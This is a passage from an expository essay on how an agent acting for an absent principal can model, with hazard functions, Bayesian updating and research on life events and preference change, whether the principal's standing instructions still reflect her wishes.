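Here s is the month of the event, r is the hazard ratio on the day it happens, and d is the time constant, the time the excess hazard takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. With r = 3 and d = 6 months, the hazard is 3 times the baseline at first, 1.74 times after six months and 1.27 times after a year.

After u months, the event has added this much to the accumulated hazard:

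h0 × (r − 1) × d × [1 − exp(−u / d)]

As u grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and the total approaches 0.01 × 2 × 6 = 0.12. The six-month step also adds 0.12, so both eventually multiply confidence by 0.887.

The step and the fade reach the same eventual effect at different speeds. By month 16, the step has had its full effect and confidence in the gift is 0.756, while the fade has had 63 percent of its effect and confidence is 0.790. By month 24 the figures are 0.698 and 0.706, a difference that hardly matters. The size and duration of the effect matter more than its shape, because doubling the time constant to 12 months would double the eventual loss of accumulated confidence, to a factor of 0.787.

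### Changes that reverse

If a changed wish can return to what it was, the agent needs a model with two states, one in which the recorded wish holds and one in which it does not. The hazard h is the rate of leaving the first state, and g is the rate of coming back to it. Confidence C then changes at the rate

dC/dt = −h × C + g × (1 − C)

The new last term lets confidence rise without any message from the principal, at a rate proportional to the chance that the wish has changed. While g and h are constant, confidence moves towards g / (g + h), and its distance from that level is multiplied by exp(−(g + h) × u) over u months.

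Suppose g is 0.1 a month, so a changed wish takes ten months on average to return. Confidence in Ana's gift is 0.939 at month 10, higher than in the one-way model because some early changes have reversed. If the bereavement triples the hazard for six months, confidence falls to 0.847 by month 16. The hazard then goes back to normal, and confidence recovers to 0.883 by month 24.

| Month | Event is a sign (L = 4) | Immediate change (p = 0.2) | Fading hazard (r = 3, d = 6) | Reversible change (g = 0.1) |
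|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before the news | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.939 |
| 10, after the news | 0.704 | 0.724 | 0.905 | 0.939 |
| 12 | 0.690 | 0.710 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| 16 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| 24 | 0.612 | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.883 |

### Evidence that preferences return

Treatment wishes can change after a hospital stay and then change back. Researchers on the ADVANCE project, which studied written instructions for medical care, interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart. They asked whether each person would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four imagined serious illnesses. They did an extra interview with 88 people who had spent more than 48 hours in hospital, on average 14 days after discharge. These patients wanted treatment less than they had before their stay. By the next annual interview, several months later, their answers had almost returned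 to the earlier level. The drop was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments.

Under a one-way model, that dip would have looked like a permanent loss of confidence. An agent could make a worse mistake by accepting a new instruction at the two-week interview and applying it for years. But the results are averages, and some patients may have changed their minds permanently.

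What a patient learns about their own health may also matter more than the hospital stay itself. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, found that most preferences stayed as important to them after an acute illness as before, though their preference for extending life was less stable. Preferences were more likely to change when people's awareness of their own health changed.

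Most of the other evidence on timing concerns willingness to take risks, because large household surveys ask the same people about it year after year. Kettlewell (2019), in *Risk preference dynamics around life events*, used an Australian panel and a fixed-effects model, which compares each person's answers with their own answers at other times, so that lifelong differences in caution aren't mistaken for effects of an event. The working-paper version, *Risk Preference Dynamics around Life Events* (2018), reports that people became less willing to take financial risks after their finances worsened, their first child was born, or a spouse or child died, and more willing after their finances improved. The effects were largest close to the event and tended to disappear over time.

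Kettlewell found little evidence that changes in spending, mental health or mood explained this. The reactions were generally stronger in people with low emotional stability, so an agent might expect a stronger reaction if it knows its principal has this trait.

In Kettlewell's data, the average preference returned to its earlier level, which fits the two-state model. If the hazard had risen and faded but changed wishes had stayed changed, the average would have moved to a new level and remained there. An agent that misread "the effect lasts two years" as two years of raised hazard would keep lowering its confidence while many people were returning to their earlier preferences.

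Some effects do last. *The shadow of the past* examined investments recorded in four waves of the US Health and Retirement Study between 2004 and 2010. People who had been physically attacked, and especially those who had lost a child, invested less in risky assets and did so less often. The link with losing a child was long-lasting. This seems at odds with Kettlewell's result for the death of a child or spouse, but Kettlewell measured how much risk people said they were willing to take, not what they owned. Someone may leave a cautious portfolio unchanged long after feeling able to take risks again.

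### Evidence that change begins early

Görlitz and Tamm (2015), in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences*, studied people's willingness to take risks in the years before and after the birth of a first child. They used a German household panel in which people rated this willingness from 0 to 10 in up to seven survey years, during which 1,243 of them had a first child. The table gives the estimated change in points, compared with the same person's answers more than three years before the birth.

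| Time from first birth | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| 2 years before | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| 1 year before | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| First year after | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged 5 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| Child aged 16 to 18 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

More than half of the women's largest drop had already happened by the year before the birth. The estimates can be distinguished from zero two years before the birth, but those for three years before are too uncertain. The birth can't have caused a change two years earlier. Görlitz and Tamm suggest that people may settle down before they become parents, and may become more cautious as part of that. They found the same pattern after taking marriage into account. An agent that learns only of the birth is therefore partly learning about a change that began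 long before it.

Browne, Jäger and colleagues (2022), in *Family changes and the willingness to take risks*, used the same German survey and question, with 7,167 people who had complete data for every wave. They also found an early change. Willingness to take risks was 0.20 points lower both in the year before a first birth and in the year of the birth. Some of the early drop may come from the pregnancy, since people know about a birth months in advance. An agent should ask when its principal first expected an event. If Ana's mother had been ill for a year, Ana might have begun rethinking her plans well before month 10.

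Browne and colleagues found that willingness to take risks did not change in the year before separation from a partner, but rose by 0.22 points in the year of the separation. They conclude that it returns to its earlier level within one to two years. But in the model that includes the year before, willingness was still 0.13 points higher two years after a separation, a statistically significant difference, so the return is less certain than it is after a birth. Married people were less willing to take risks for as long as they were married, with no extra change around the wedding.

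The two German studies disagree about how long the effect of a first birth lasts. Browne and colleagues found that it was almost gone a year later, while Görlitz and Tamm still detected it in women about ten years after the birth. The samples differ in age, with an average of 53 in the later study and an upper limit of 64 in the earlier one. Browne and colleagues also estimated the effect of having a child at home separately from the effect of a recent birth. Whatever the reason, analyses of the same survey can produce very different estimates, so an agent should treat any single published duration as rough.

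An agent also cannot turn these averages into a hazard ratio. An average drop of 0.6 points could mean that every new mother became slightly more cautious, or that one in five dropped by three points and the rest did not change. Only a drop as large as three points would be likely to overturn a standing instruction about investments.

### Recent events in Dutch records

*Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) links a survey of 4,282 working people, conducted in May and June 2020, to official Dutch records of marriages, divorces and first births, so the dates of these events don't depend on people's memories. Participants rated their own patience, generosity and willingness to take risks, and also made choices that could earn them real money.

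The design compares people who had just experienced an event with people who had experienced it more than three years earlier. In the case of divorce, both groups have divorced, so differences between them should not simply reflect the kind of person who divorces. However, the design cannot detect a permanent effect, because both groups would have it.

In one set of lottery choices, people who divorced in 2019 took fewer risks than people divorced for longer, by 0.35 on a standardised scale. The difference was 0.23 for people who divorced in 2018 and zero for those who divorced in 2017. This looks like an effect that disappears within about three years, but Bokern and colleagues asked each person about these preferences only during a single two-month period, so they could not see whether the divorced participants had already become cautious before their divorces.

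Recently divorced people also rated themselves as more patient, though they did not make more patient choices with money. New parents took more risks in the same lottery task, whereas parents in the Australian and German panels had been less willing to take risks after a first birth. People who married in 2019 shared more money with a stranger but did not describe themselves as more generous.

These results are based on very few people, including only 21 who divorced in 2019. Bokern and colleagues estimated 72 separate effects of recent events in their main comparisons, and five were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce three or four. The divorce result for lotteries is the strongest of the five, with a p-value of about 0.001. The others are weak evidence that the events had any effect. Bokern and colleagues acknowledge that their small numbers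 could also have hidden real effects. They advise financial institutions to consider when they measured a client's preferences, since a recent divorce or birth may have shifted them temporarily.

### Signs and causes

To judge whether a wish still holds, an agent needs a reliable association between the event and changed wishes, but it doesn't need to know that the event caused the change. If 30 percent of people in Ben's position who file for divorce no longer want to save with their spouse, distrust of 0.30 is correct whether the change led to the filing, the filing led to the change, or a long quarrel led to both.

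The distinction affects when the agent should act on its doubt. If Ben's filing is a sign, the change has either happened already or is no more likely to happen now than in any other month, so asking Ben in month 10 would settle the matter about as well as asking ever could.

If the bereavement affects Ana's wishes slowly, asking her the day after the funeral would settle much less. She may truthfully say that she wants the charity gift to continue, but with the hazard tripled, she has a 16.5 percent chance of changing her mind in the next six months, compared with 5.8 percent in an ordinary six months. Her answer would need checking again sooner than usual.

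An event can be evidence that wishes have already changed and also make later changes more likely. If Ben's divorce also triples the hazard for six months, perhaps because he has to reorganise his money, confidence falls to 0.704 at once and then to 0.588 by month 16. The agent applies Bayes' rule on the day of the news, then uses the higher hazard for the next six months.

Knowing the cause of an event matters more when the principal's situation differs from the cases the numbers come from. Suppose people who take a job in another city are twice as likely to have already lost interest in their local charities, because people with weaker ties to a place are more willing to leave it. When Ana accepts her new post in month 14, this would raise distrust of the gift from 0.131 to 0.231, even before the move has had any effect. But suppose the agent then learns that her employer closed the local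 office and transferred all of its staff. Her move is no longer evidence about her attachment to the town, and distrust should return to 0.131. The move could still change her wishes later, once she has settled elsewhere.

### Overlapping events

Ana's bereavement and relocation overlap. Suppose the death triples the hazard from month 10 to month 16, and the new post doubles it for six months from month 14. During months 14 to 16, both effects apply. In the Cox model their ratios multiply, so the hazard is

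h0 × r1 × r2 = 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06 a month

The accumulated hazard at month 16 is then 0.10 + 4 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.34, and confidence in the charity gift is 0.712.

The agent could instead add the excess rates. The death adds 0.02 a month to the baseline and the move adds 0.01:

h0 × (r1 + r2 − 1) = 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 a month

This gives an accumulated hazard of 0.30 and confidence of 0.741. The gap is small because the ratios are modest and the events overlap for only two months. With ratios of 10 and 8, multiplying would give 80 times the baseline and adding would give 17 times.

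Multiplication makes sense if each event makes Ana more responsive to the other, for instance if grief leaves her readier to cut ties with the town she is leaving. Addition makes sense if each gives her a separate reason to reconsider. Researchers can test this by adding an interaction term to the Cox model, which lets the combined ratio differ from the product of the two:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + c × x1 × x2)

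If c is zero, the ratios multiply. If c is negative, the combined effect is smaller than the product. Estimating c requires enough people who have had both events close together, and they are hard to find. Bokern and colleagues analysed marriage, divorce and parenthood separately because so few of their participants had more than one event. They reached the same conclusions when they put all three into one regression, but that regression had no interaction terms. Without better data, the agent can calculate confidence with c at zero and again with c negative, and see whether the choice affects its decision.

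Sometimes two events, such as a separation and a divorce, are stages of the same process. German couples usually have to live apart for a year before they can divorce. In estimates that did not include the years before and after each event, Browne and colleagues found that willingness to take risks rose by 0.21 points in the year of a separation but only 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the year of the divorce. An agent that gave both events a full effect would count the same breakup twice. If it waited for the divorce before reacting, it would be about a year late, and much of the effect on risk taking might already have passed.

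## Which wishes an event puts in doubt

The calculations so far cover only the charity gift, but Ana left four instructions, and her bereavement and new post do not affect them equally. An agent that kept a single distrust score for Ana and raised it after every important event in her life would misjudge most of these instructions. The table gives each event a separate illustrative hazard ratio for each instruction. It keeps the baseline of 0.01 a month and the six-month effect windows, and multiplies the ratios where the windows overlap.

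| Instruction | Mother's death, month 10 | Post in another city, month 14 | Confidence at month 16 | Confidence at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay part of the care bill | Purpose ends at once | No further effect | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Give to the local charity | 3 | 2 | 0.712 | 0.631 |
| Keep the flat | 1.5 | 8 | 0.670 | 0.468 |
| Hold the shares | 1 | 1 | 0.852 | 0.787 |

The four confidences at month 16 average 0.56. An agent that used this average for every wish would think it more likely than not that Ana wants to keep paying for her dead mother's care, and would doubt her wish about the shares three times as much as it should. The ranking of the wishes also changes over time. Just before Ana accepts the post, confidence is lower for the gift (0.803) than for the flat (0.852), but two months later this order is reversed.

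These ratios are guesses. A real agent would also need a separate baseline for each kind of wish, since people probably reconsider their donations more often than their homes. To guess better, the agent has to know why Ana gave each instruction.

### Basic and derived wishes

Ana wanted her mother to be well looked after. This was a basic wish, which she held for its own sake. Her wish to pay the care home was a derived wish, which she held because she believed the money served the basic one. Her mother's death made that belief false and ended the derived wish, but Ana cared about her mother no less. Courts look for a similar loss of purpose when they apply legal rules on changed circumstances.

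An instruction seldom shows which kind of wish is behind it. Ana might give to the charity because she loves the town, because a friend runs it, or for no further reason. She may also have two reasons. If she is fond of the flat and thinks it is a good investment, a fall in house prices removes only the second reason.

When a principal's beliefs change but their basic wishes don't, the agent may be able to work out the new derived wish. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. The guest phones to find out, then prefers the wine that matches the answer. Anyone who knew both preferences and the hosts' answer could choose the wine for the guest.

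Suppose Ana's basic wish is for safe savings, and she told the agent to hold the shares because she believed the company was sound. In month 18, the agent reads news of fraud at the company. Bradley uses a decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a prospect is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. For the shares, that gives

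value of holding = P(sound) × value if sound + P(fraud) × value if fraud

Suppose that, on a made-up scale, the shares are worth 10 to Ana if the company is sound and −40 if it is fraudulent, and an insured savings account is worth 4. At a 2 percent chance of fraud, holding the shares is worth 9 on average, more than the account. If the news raises the chance to 60 percent, holding them is worth −20. Ana prefers the account once the chance of fraud passes 12 percent, although none of the three values has changed.

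The agent can therefore be fairly sure that Ana would want it to sell the shares, though she never told it to. If the wish for safe savings has a hazard of only 0.001 a month, confidence in it at month 18 is 0.982. If the agent is also 90 percent sure that Ana held the shares for safety and would choose the account instead, its confidence in selling is 0.88. The 90 percent is the weakest of these estimates. Ana may be keeping the shares because her father left them to her, or the price may have collapsed before the agent read the news, in which case selling would protect very little.

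### When a basic wish changes

The wine example works only if the phone call affects the guest's preferences solely through the answer. Bradley notes that this can fail. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may also have other attitudes changed, in ways that the snake's presence alone would not explain.

A bereavement can have both kinds of effect. When Ana's mother dies, Ana learns that her mother no longer needs care, and the agent can work out what follows from that. Grief may also change how much Ana cares about her career, her money or her town, and the agent can't infer from her earlier wishes what she will care about instead.

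A religious conversion presents the same difficulty. If Ana joins a church, the agent can look up its teaching on giving, but it can't tell how strictly she will follow that teaching, or whether the local charity still matters to her. It could estimate this from what other converts do, but an estimate for converts in general is a much weaker basis for acting than a deduction from Ana's own wishes.

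When an event undermines the belief behind a derived wish, the agent updates the belief and works out the wish again. If the event may have changed a basic wish, the agent has only a hazard ratio, which it can use to lower its confidence in the old wish but not to infer a new one.

The ratio should reflect how easily a wish changes rather than how strongly Ana feels it. A teenager can love a band intensely and lose interest by the summer, and someone with only a mild liking for window seats may keep it for life.

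### The case for fixed tastes

Scholars disagree about whether basic wishes change at all. Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice have no place for a genuine change of preference. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* is the best-known defence of treating preferences as fixed. In it, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They say that when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for an explanation in prices or incomes and never attribute the change to taste.

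Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" treats the cost of producing something like music appreciation as its price. In the paper's theory, people want such things rather than goods as such, and produce them for themselves from goods, time and skill. Listening to music builds skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation. The price of appreciation falls and people consume more of it, although they value it exactly as they did before.

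By contrast, each dose of heroin makes future euphoria harder to produce. If users' demand for euphoria falls only slightly as a result, they take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

Ana's charity gift would fit this theory if she gives partly to see the results. After she moves, seeing them requires a long journey, so the same donation gives her less of what she wants. She might stop giving even if her values stayed the same.

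If Stigler and Becker are right, basic wishes never change, and the agent can in principle always work out the new derived ones. If they are also right that tastes are much the same in everyone, the agent could learn what Ana wants by watching other people in her new circumstances.

The main objection is that an economist can defend the claim that tastes are fixed against almost any evidence by supposing some hidden cost or skill. Such suppositions may be no less arbitrary than the changes of taste they replace. The heroin example is also awkward because the drug acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it left people's basic wants unchanged.

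Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. It does yield predictions, such as that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should do little to reduce addicts' use of it, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce use a lot.

Before concluding that a bereavement has changed who Ana is, her agent should first check whether she has inherited money, lost a reason to travel home or acquired a house to clear. But it should not assume that such circumstances will always explain a change in her wishes.

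### Letting desires change too

Bradley (2008) compares three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. The classical conditioning model explains every change of preference by new information. The Jeffrey conditioning model also lets prior beliefs change, but keeps basic desires fixed. The generalised conditioning model lets basic desires change too.

Classical conditioning is enough for the care payments, because the agent knows for certain that Ana's mother has died. Jeffrey's version suits uncertain evidence, such as a rumour that raises the probability of fraud from 2 to 30 percent. A conversion needs the generalised model. An agent would do well to try the three in that order, because only the first two let it derive Ana's new wishes from her old ones.

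Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that the generalised model gives ambiguous advice when one preference changes and others have to adjust. He imagines someone who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, this person comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. The old ranking can't survive, but three new ones are possible:

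- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Bradley's model doesn't determine which of these rankings to adopt. Grüne-Yanoff recommends a principle of conservatism: change no more than consistency requires. That excludes the last ranking, which reverses all three of the original comparisons while the others reverse only two each, but it still leaves two candidates. If Ana's agent learned that she now prefers a hospice to the local charity, it would face the same uncertainty about where to rank a third charity on her list.

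Grüne-Yanoff proposes repairing the model with a measure of how similar the old and new preferences are. Bradley is modest about such methods, and in the earlier paper calls the rules for revising beliefs tools for judgement more than laws of logic. A gap that matters more to Ana's agent is that the generalised model can't predict whether a bereavement will change a desire. It describes only what follows once the desire has changed, so the agent still needs a hazard ratio.

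### Reasons that come to mind

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a way to connect events to preferences. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to them at the time. They call this set of properties the person's motivational state, M. The person also has a stable ranking of combinations of properties. For any two options x and y,

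x is at least as good as y in state M exactly when the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has

Someone who has had gallstones, for instance, may start choosing food for health and stop caring whether it tastes rich. The ranking has stayed the same, but different properties now count.

Suppose Ana ranks "cares for the dying" above "helps my town", and prefers a charity with either property to one with neither. Before her mother's illness, she thought only about her town, so she preferred the local charity to a hospice elsewhere. After her mother's death, both properties matter to her, so she prefers the hospice. If she later stops thinking about dying, she will prefer the local charity again.

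This account gives a reason to expect some changes to reverse, as the average willingness to take risks did in Kettlewell's Australian data. It also suits an agent, because in Dietrich and List's model observable circumstances determine which properties matter. If the agent knew Ana's ranking and how a bereavement redirects her attention, it could predict her new preference instead of only doubting the old one.

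Dietrich and List respond to the objection that the model could explain anything, since a theorist can always claim that some new property has become important, by arguing that even one added assumption makes it testable. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference, because three properties can be present or absent in only eight combinations. But an agent would need far more detail to use the model, including a ranking that Ana herself may be unable to state.

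They also argue that information alone can't account for every change. If it could, people would have to assign some probability in advance to every outcome that later mattered to them, so nothing could completely surprise them. And people would never need to guard against their own future preferences, as a recovering alcoholic does by staying out of a bar.

Their own model has a similar limit, because its ranking of properties never changes. If Ana ranks religious observance below having no such obligation, no shift in her attention can make her want to be observant. A convert's ranking has presumably changed, but Dietrich and List don't describe how that happens.

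### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses changes of this deeper kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent, and others include going to war and moving to a new country. She concludes that people cannot choose such an experience rationally by estimating beforehand how good it will be for them. They can only ask whether they want to find out what their new life and self will be like.

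For Ana's agent, this casts doubt even on instructions written with the event in mind. If Ana had left a note saying "if I have a child, sell the flat", she would have written it before she knew what she would want as a mother. The agent should treat the birth as a reason to check whether the note still holds, as well as a reason to follow it.

Critics of Paul say that people can learn a good deal from others. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argued in 2015 that testimony and other people's behaviour can show someone how valuable an experience is likely to be, even if they can't imagine what it feels like. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for ordinary ones. Paul replies that averages are too coarse for predicting how a particular person's life will go.

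The agent has an easier task than the one Paul describes, because it doesn't need to know what motherhood feels like. As with Ben's divorce, it can decide how much to doubt a wish from how often people in the same position change theirs. Paul's answer applies more strongly when the agent has to decide what to do instead, since new parents who abandon the same plan may choose quite different alternatives.

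### How doubt spreads between linked wishes

A change in one wish can affect others that depend on it. When only desires change and beliefs stay fixed, Bradley's generalised model reduces to a simple formula, which Grüne-Yanoff sets out. If the value of some outcome A changes, and the value of A not happening stays the same, then for any option X

new value of X = old value of X + (change in value of A) × P(A given X)

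Suppose the new post lowers the value Ana places on one day moving back to her home town by 10 points. She has a 60 percent chance of moving back if she keeps the flat and a 10 percent chance if she sells it. Keeping the flat therefore loses 6 points and selling it loses 1, so the comparison shifts 5 points towards selling.

Giving to the charity has a weaker link with moving back. If her chance of moving back is 45 percent when she gives and 35 percent when she doesn't, the shift is only 1 point. Her chance of moving back is 40 percent whether she holds or sells the shares, so both options lose 4 points and her preference between them doesn't change.

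Doubt can also spread in the other direction, from a derived wish to the basic wish behind it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Ana still wants to move back. If she does, the agent is 95 percent confident in each of her wishes about the flat and the gift. If she doesn't, its confidence is 20 percent for the flat and 50 percent for the gift. Its overall confidence in the gift is therefore 81.5 percent.

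The agent then learns that Ana has decided to sell the flat. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she still wants to move back drops from 70 percent to about 13 percent, and confidence in the gift falls to 0.557. As with a transfer forced by her employer, the effect depends on the reason. If she is selling because a surveyor found the building unsafe, confidence in the gift should stay at 0.815.

An agent can easily doubt too few wishes when the record never mentions what links them. Besides the care bill, Ana might be paying for a taxi account for her mother's hospital visits and a phone in her mother's name. She makes all three payments because she believes her mother is alive, so they all lose their purpose on the day her mother dies. An agent that cancelled only the payment labelled "care" would leave the others running. STALE, the benchmark that includes the example of the cyclist's broken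 leg, tests AI systems for this kind of failure.

The opposite error is to suspend everything after a death. The insurance on the flat could lapse, and the charity could lose a donor who still wanted to give. Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for conservatism help explain why this would be wrong. People often forget why they formed a preference, so the preference may be all that remains of careful thinking. They also need reasonably stable preferences to carry out long plans. Ana spent time deciding what to do with her money and her home, and her agent can't easily redo that work for her.

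However, conservatism is advice about how Ana should revise her preferences, and grieving people may not follow it. They may drop plans unrelated to the death, or keep up a payment that no longer makes sense to anyone else. The agent can reasonably use conservatism as a default for wishes with no known link to the event, as long as it allows for links it doesn't know about.

Ana could have prevented much of the trouble by adding a reason to each instruction before she left. If she had written "hold these shares while the company looks safe" instead of "hold these shares", the agent would have known what to do in month 18.

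## Learning from incomplete reports and from silence

So far, Ana's agent has known for certain that her mother died in month 10. In practice, it might see only a condolence message in Ana's inbox, or a death notice for someone with the same name. It might also hear nothing for months because nobody thought to tell it.

### Weighing a report

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in a given month that Ana's mother dies. If she does, a report reaches the agent that month 90 percent of the time. In months when she doesn't, a false report appears 0.5 percent of the time. Out of 100,000 such months, 1,000 include a death, and 900 of those produce a report. The other 99,000 produce 495 false reports. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report is true is

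P(death | report) = 900 / (900 + 495) = 0.645

More than a third of these reports are false, even though errors are rare, because months without a death far outnumber months with one. If Ana's mother were gravely ill, with a 10 percent chance of dying each month, the same report would be 95 percent likely to be true.

The agent then averages its confidence over the two possibilities:

confidence = P(event) × confidence if it happened + P(no event) × confidence if it did not

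For the charity gift at month 16, this gives 0.645 × 0.756 + 0.355 × 0.852 = 0.790. An agent that treated the report as proven would use 0.756, and one that dismissed it would use 0.852.

The average is less helpful for the care payments. At month 10 it is about 0.32, but either Ana's mother is dead and the payments have no purpose, or she is alive and still needs them. Paying a third of the bill would be wrong in both cases.

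A second report can make the death nearly certain if it comes from an independent source. Each report is 180 times as likely after a death as without one, so two of them raise the probability of death to 99.7 percent. But a cousin's message adds almost nothing if the cousin is only repeating the death notice that the agent has already read.

### Late and missed reports

Suppose the agent learns in month 16 that Ana's mother died in month 10. It should start the effect window in month 10, which immediately lowers its confidence in the gift from 0.852 to 0.756. If it started the window in month 16, it would not apply the full effect until month 22.

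Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet. Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2018), in *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, warn that ignoring these accidents leads to systematic underestimates. To estimate the total for each past date, they divide the number of reported accidents by the probability that an accident on that date would have been reported by now.

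A company whose agents act for 5,000 absent principals could do the same. If it has heard of 20 bereavements from last month, and usually hears of 40 percent that soon, then about 50 have probably happened, and about 30 of the other 4,980 principals have lost someone without their agents knowing. The method is unreliable for very recent dates and small numbers, so Ana's agent can't learn much by applying it to her case alone. The agent would have to estimate reporting delays from other people's cases.

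Crevecoeur and colleagues also treat days on which few reports arrive, such as Sundays, as if they were shorter. A week without news over Christmas is then weaker evidence that nothing happened than a week without news in March.

Their method covers only accidents that someone eventually reports, but Ana's agent may never hear of some events. Suppose that any death not reported in the month it happens is never reported. If the agent has heard nothing in 24 months, the chance that Ana's mother has died is still about 3 percent. If only 30 percent of deaths produced a report, the chance would be 16 percent, and if none did, it would be 21 percent. An agent that hears little should assume that some events have happened without its knowledge.

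Medical researchers have methods for using a covariate that they observe only occasionally. Nevo, Hamada and colleagues (2018) studied aspirin use and survival among 1,371 people with colorectal cancer in *A novel calibration framework for survival analysis*. The patients answered questionnaires every two years. A common shortcut is to carry each answer forward until the next one. If a patient was not taking aspirin after one year but was after two and a half, this shortcut dates the start at two and a half years, although the patient could have started much earlier.

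Nevo and colleagues use a probability instead. If P is the probability that the event has happened and r is its hazard ratio, the expected hazard is

h0 × [1 + P × (r − 1)]

Suppose the agent last heard in month 4 that Ana's mother was alive. If her risk of dying is 1 percent a month, the chance that she has died by month 10 is 5.9 percent, and the hazard for the charity gift is 1.12 times the baseline. If she was gravely ill in month 4, the chance is 47 percent and the hazard is 1.94 times the baseline. The aspirin researchers also used background facts like this, because patients who had taken aspirin before their diagnosis started again sooner.

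Carrying old answers forward can also distort the published hazard ratios that an agent might rely on. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020) warn in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* that it can bias an estimated effect towards zero, which moves the hazard ratio closer to 1.

### Confidence when events are random

To forecast its confidence in month 24, or to allow for events it has missed, the agent has to average over everything that might happen:

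C(t) = E[exp(−H(t))]

Here C(t) is the expected confidence, H(t) is the accumulated hazard, which now depends on random events, and E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Averaging the hazard before putting it into the survival formula gives too low a confidence that the wish still holds. Suppose there is an even chance that an event in month 10 multiplied the hazard by 20 for six months. Averaging the confidence with the event and the confidence without it gives 0.562 at month 16, while averaging the hazards gives 0.482. The results differ because a wish that has lasted until month 15 probably belongs to someone who did not experience the event.

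Yashin and Manton (1997), in *Effects of Unobserved and Partially Observed Covariate Processes on System Failure*, give the correct version. At each moment u, the agent averages the hazard only over the cases in which the wish still holds:

C(t) = exp(−∫ E[h(u) | wish still holds at u] du), with the integral running from 0 to t

If the agent has observed some events but not others, it also limits the average to cases that match what it has seen.

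The calculation is much easier if events arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a month and each has, on average, a probability m of changing the wish. Events that change the wish then arrive at a rate of λ × m, and the wish survives if none has arrived. With the ordinary baseline added,

C(t) = exp(−(h0 + λ × m) × t)

Hjort (2026), in *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics*, derives a more general form of the event term, in which the rate can vary over time. Only the average of m matters, so the result is the same whether every event has a one in ten chance of changing the wish or one event in ten is certain to change it.

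The bereavement in the charity gift example multiplies later confidence by 0.887, so m is about 0.113. If Ana has an event of similar weight every 20 months on average, and the agent hears of none of them, these events add about 0.0057 a month to the hazard. That lowers confidence at month 24 from 0.787 to 0.687. The 0.687 is slightly too low, because the formula applies each event's whole effect at once. But an agent that kept using 0.787 would be assuming that nothing important had happened to Ana in two years.

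The agent should check where its baseline came from before making this adjustment. If the baseline comes from a survey that followed ordinary people without recording their life events, it already includes the average effect of those events, and adding λ × m would count that effect twice.

### When silence is evidence

Ana's own silence can also tell the agent something about her wishes. At month 16, after the bereavement, its distrust of the charity gift is 0.244. Suppose three more months pass without a word from her. If her wish had already changed, there is a probability of 0.6 that she would have written by now. If it had not, she would not have written. The probability that her wish had changed by month 16 is then

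0.244 × 0.4 / (0.244 × 0.4 + 0.756) = 0.114

Three months of silence have more than halved the agent's distrust of the wish as it stood in month 16. But Ana may have changed her mind since then and not yet written. If such changes occur at the baseline hazard, distrust in month 19 could be as high as 0.14.

If Ana cannot write, she will be silent whether or not her wish has changed, so the silence is not evidence and the figure for month 16 stays at 0.244. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that she can write, the probability of a letter after a change drops to 0.3, and distrust falls only to 0.184. A letter about something else, such as one in month 18 asking about the boiler, would help because it would show the agent that Ana could have mentioned the charity and didn't.

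Silence can also raise distrust. Suppose Ana usually answers the agent's quarterly summary, and does so 80 percent of the time when she is happy with her instructions. Silence is then twice as likely if her wish has changed (0.4) as if it has not (0.2), and distrust rises from 0.244 to 0.39. In general, the agent multiplies the odds of a change by

P(silence | wish changed) / P(silence | wish unchanged)

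It should consider why people stay silent before applying the same ratio again every three months. If Ana were equally likely to write in each three-month period, six months of silence would lower the original 0.244 to 0.05. But the 0.6 may mean that six people in ten write promptly and the rest never do. In that case, silence in the second three months is no further evidence, and the figure stays at 0.114.

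The event that raised the doubt may also affect how likely Ana is to write. She might normally report a change of mind within weeks but ignore her post while she is grieving. Researchers face the same problem with donors who stop answering questionnaires once they lose interest, and Andersen and colleagues recommend recording why each person left a study. If Ana told the agent she would be on a three-month expedition, her silence during it is no cause for concern. If she stops answering without explanation, she may be ill or going through a separation, and either could make a change of wishes more likely.

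### Outside events and Ana's own conduct

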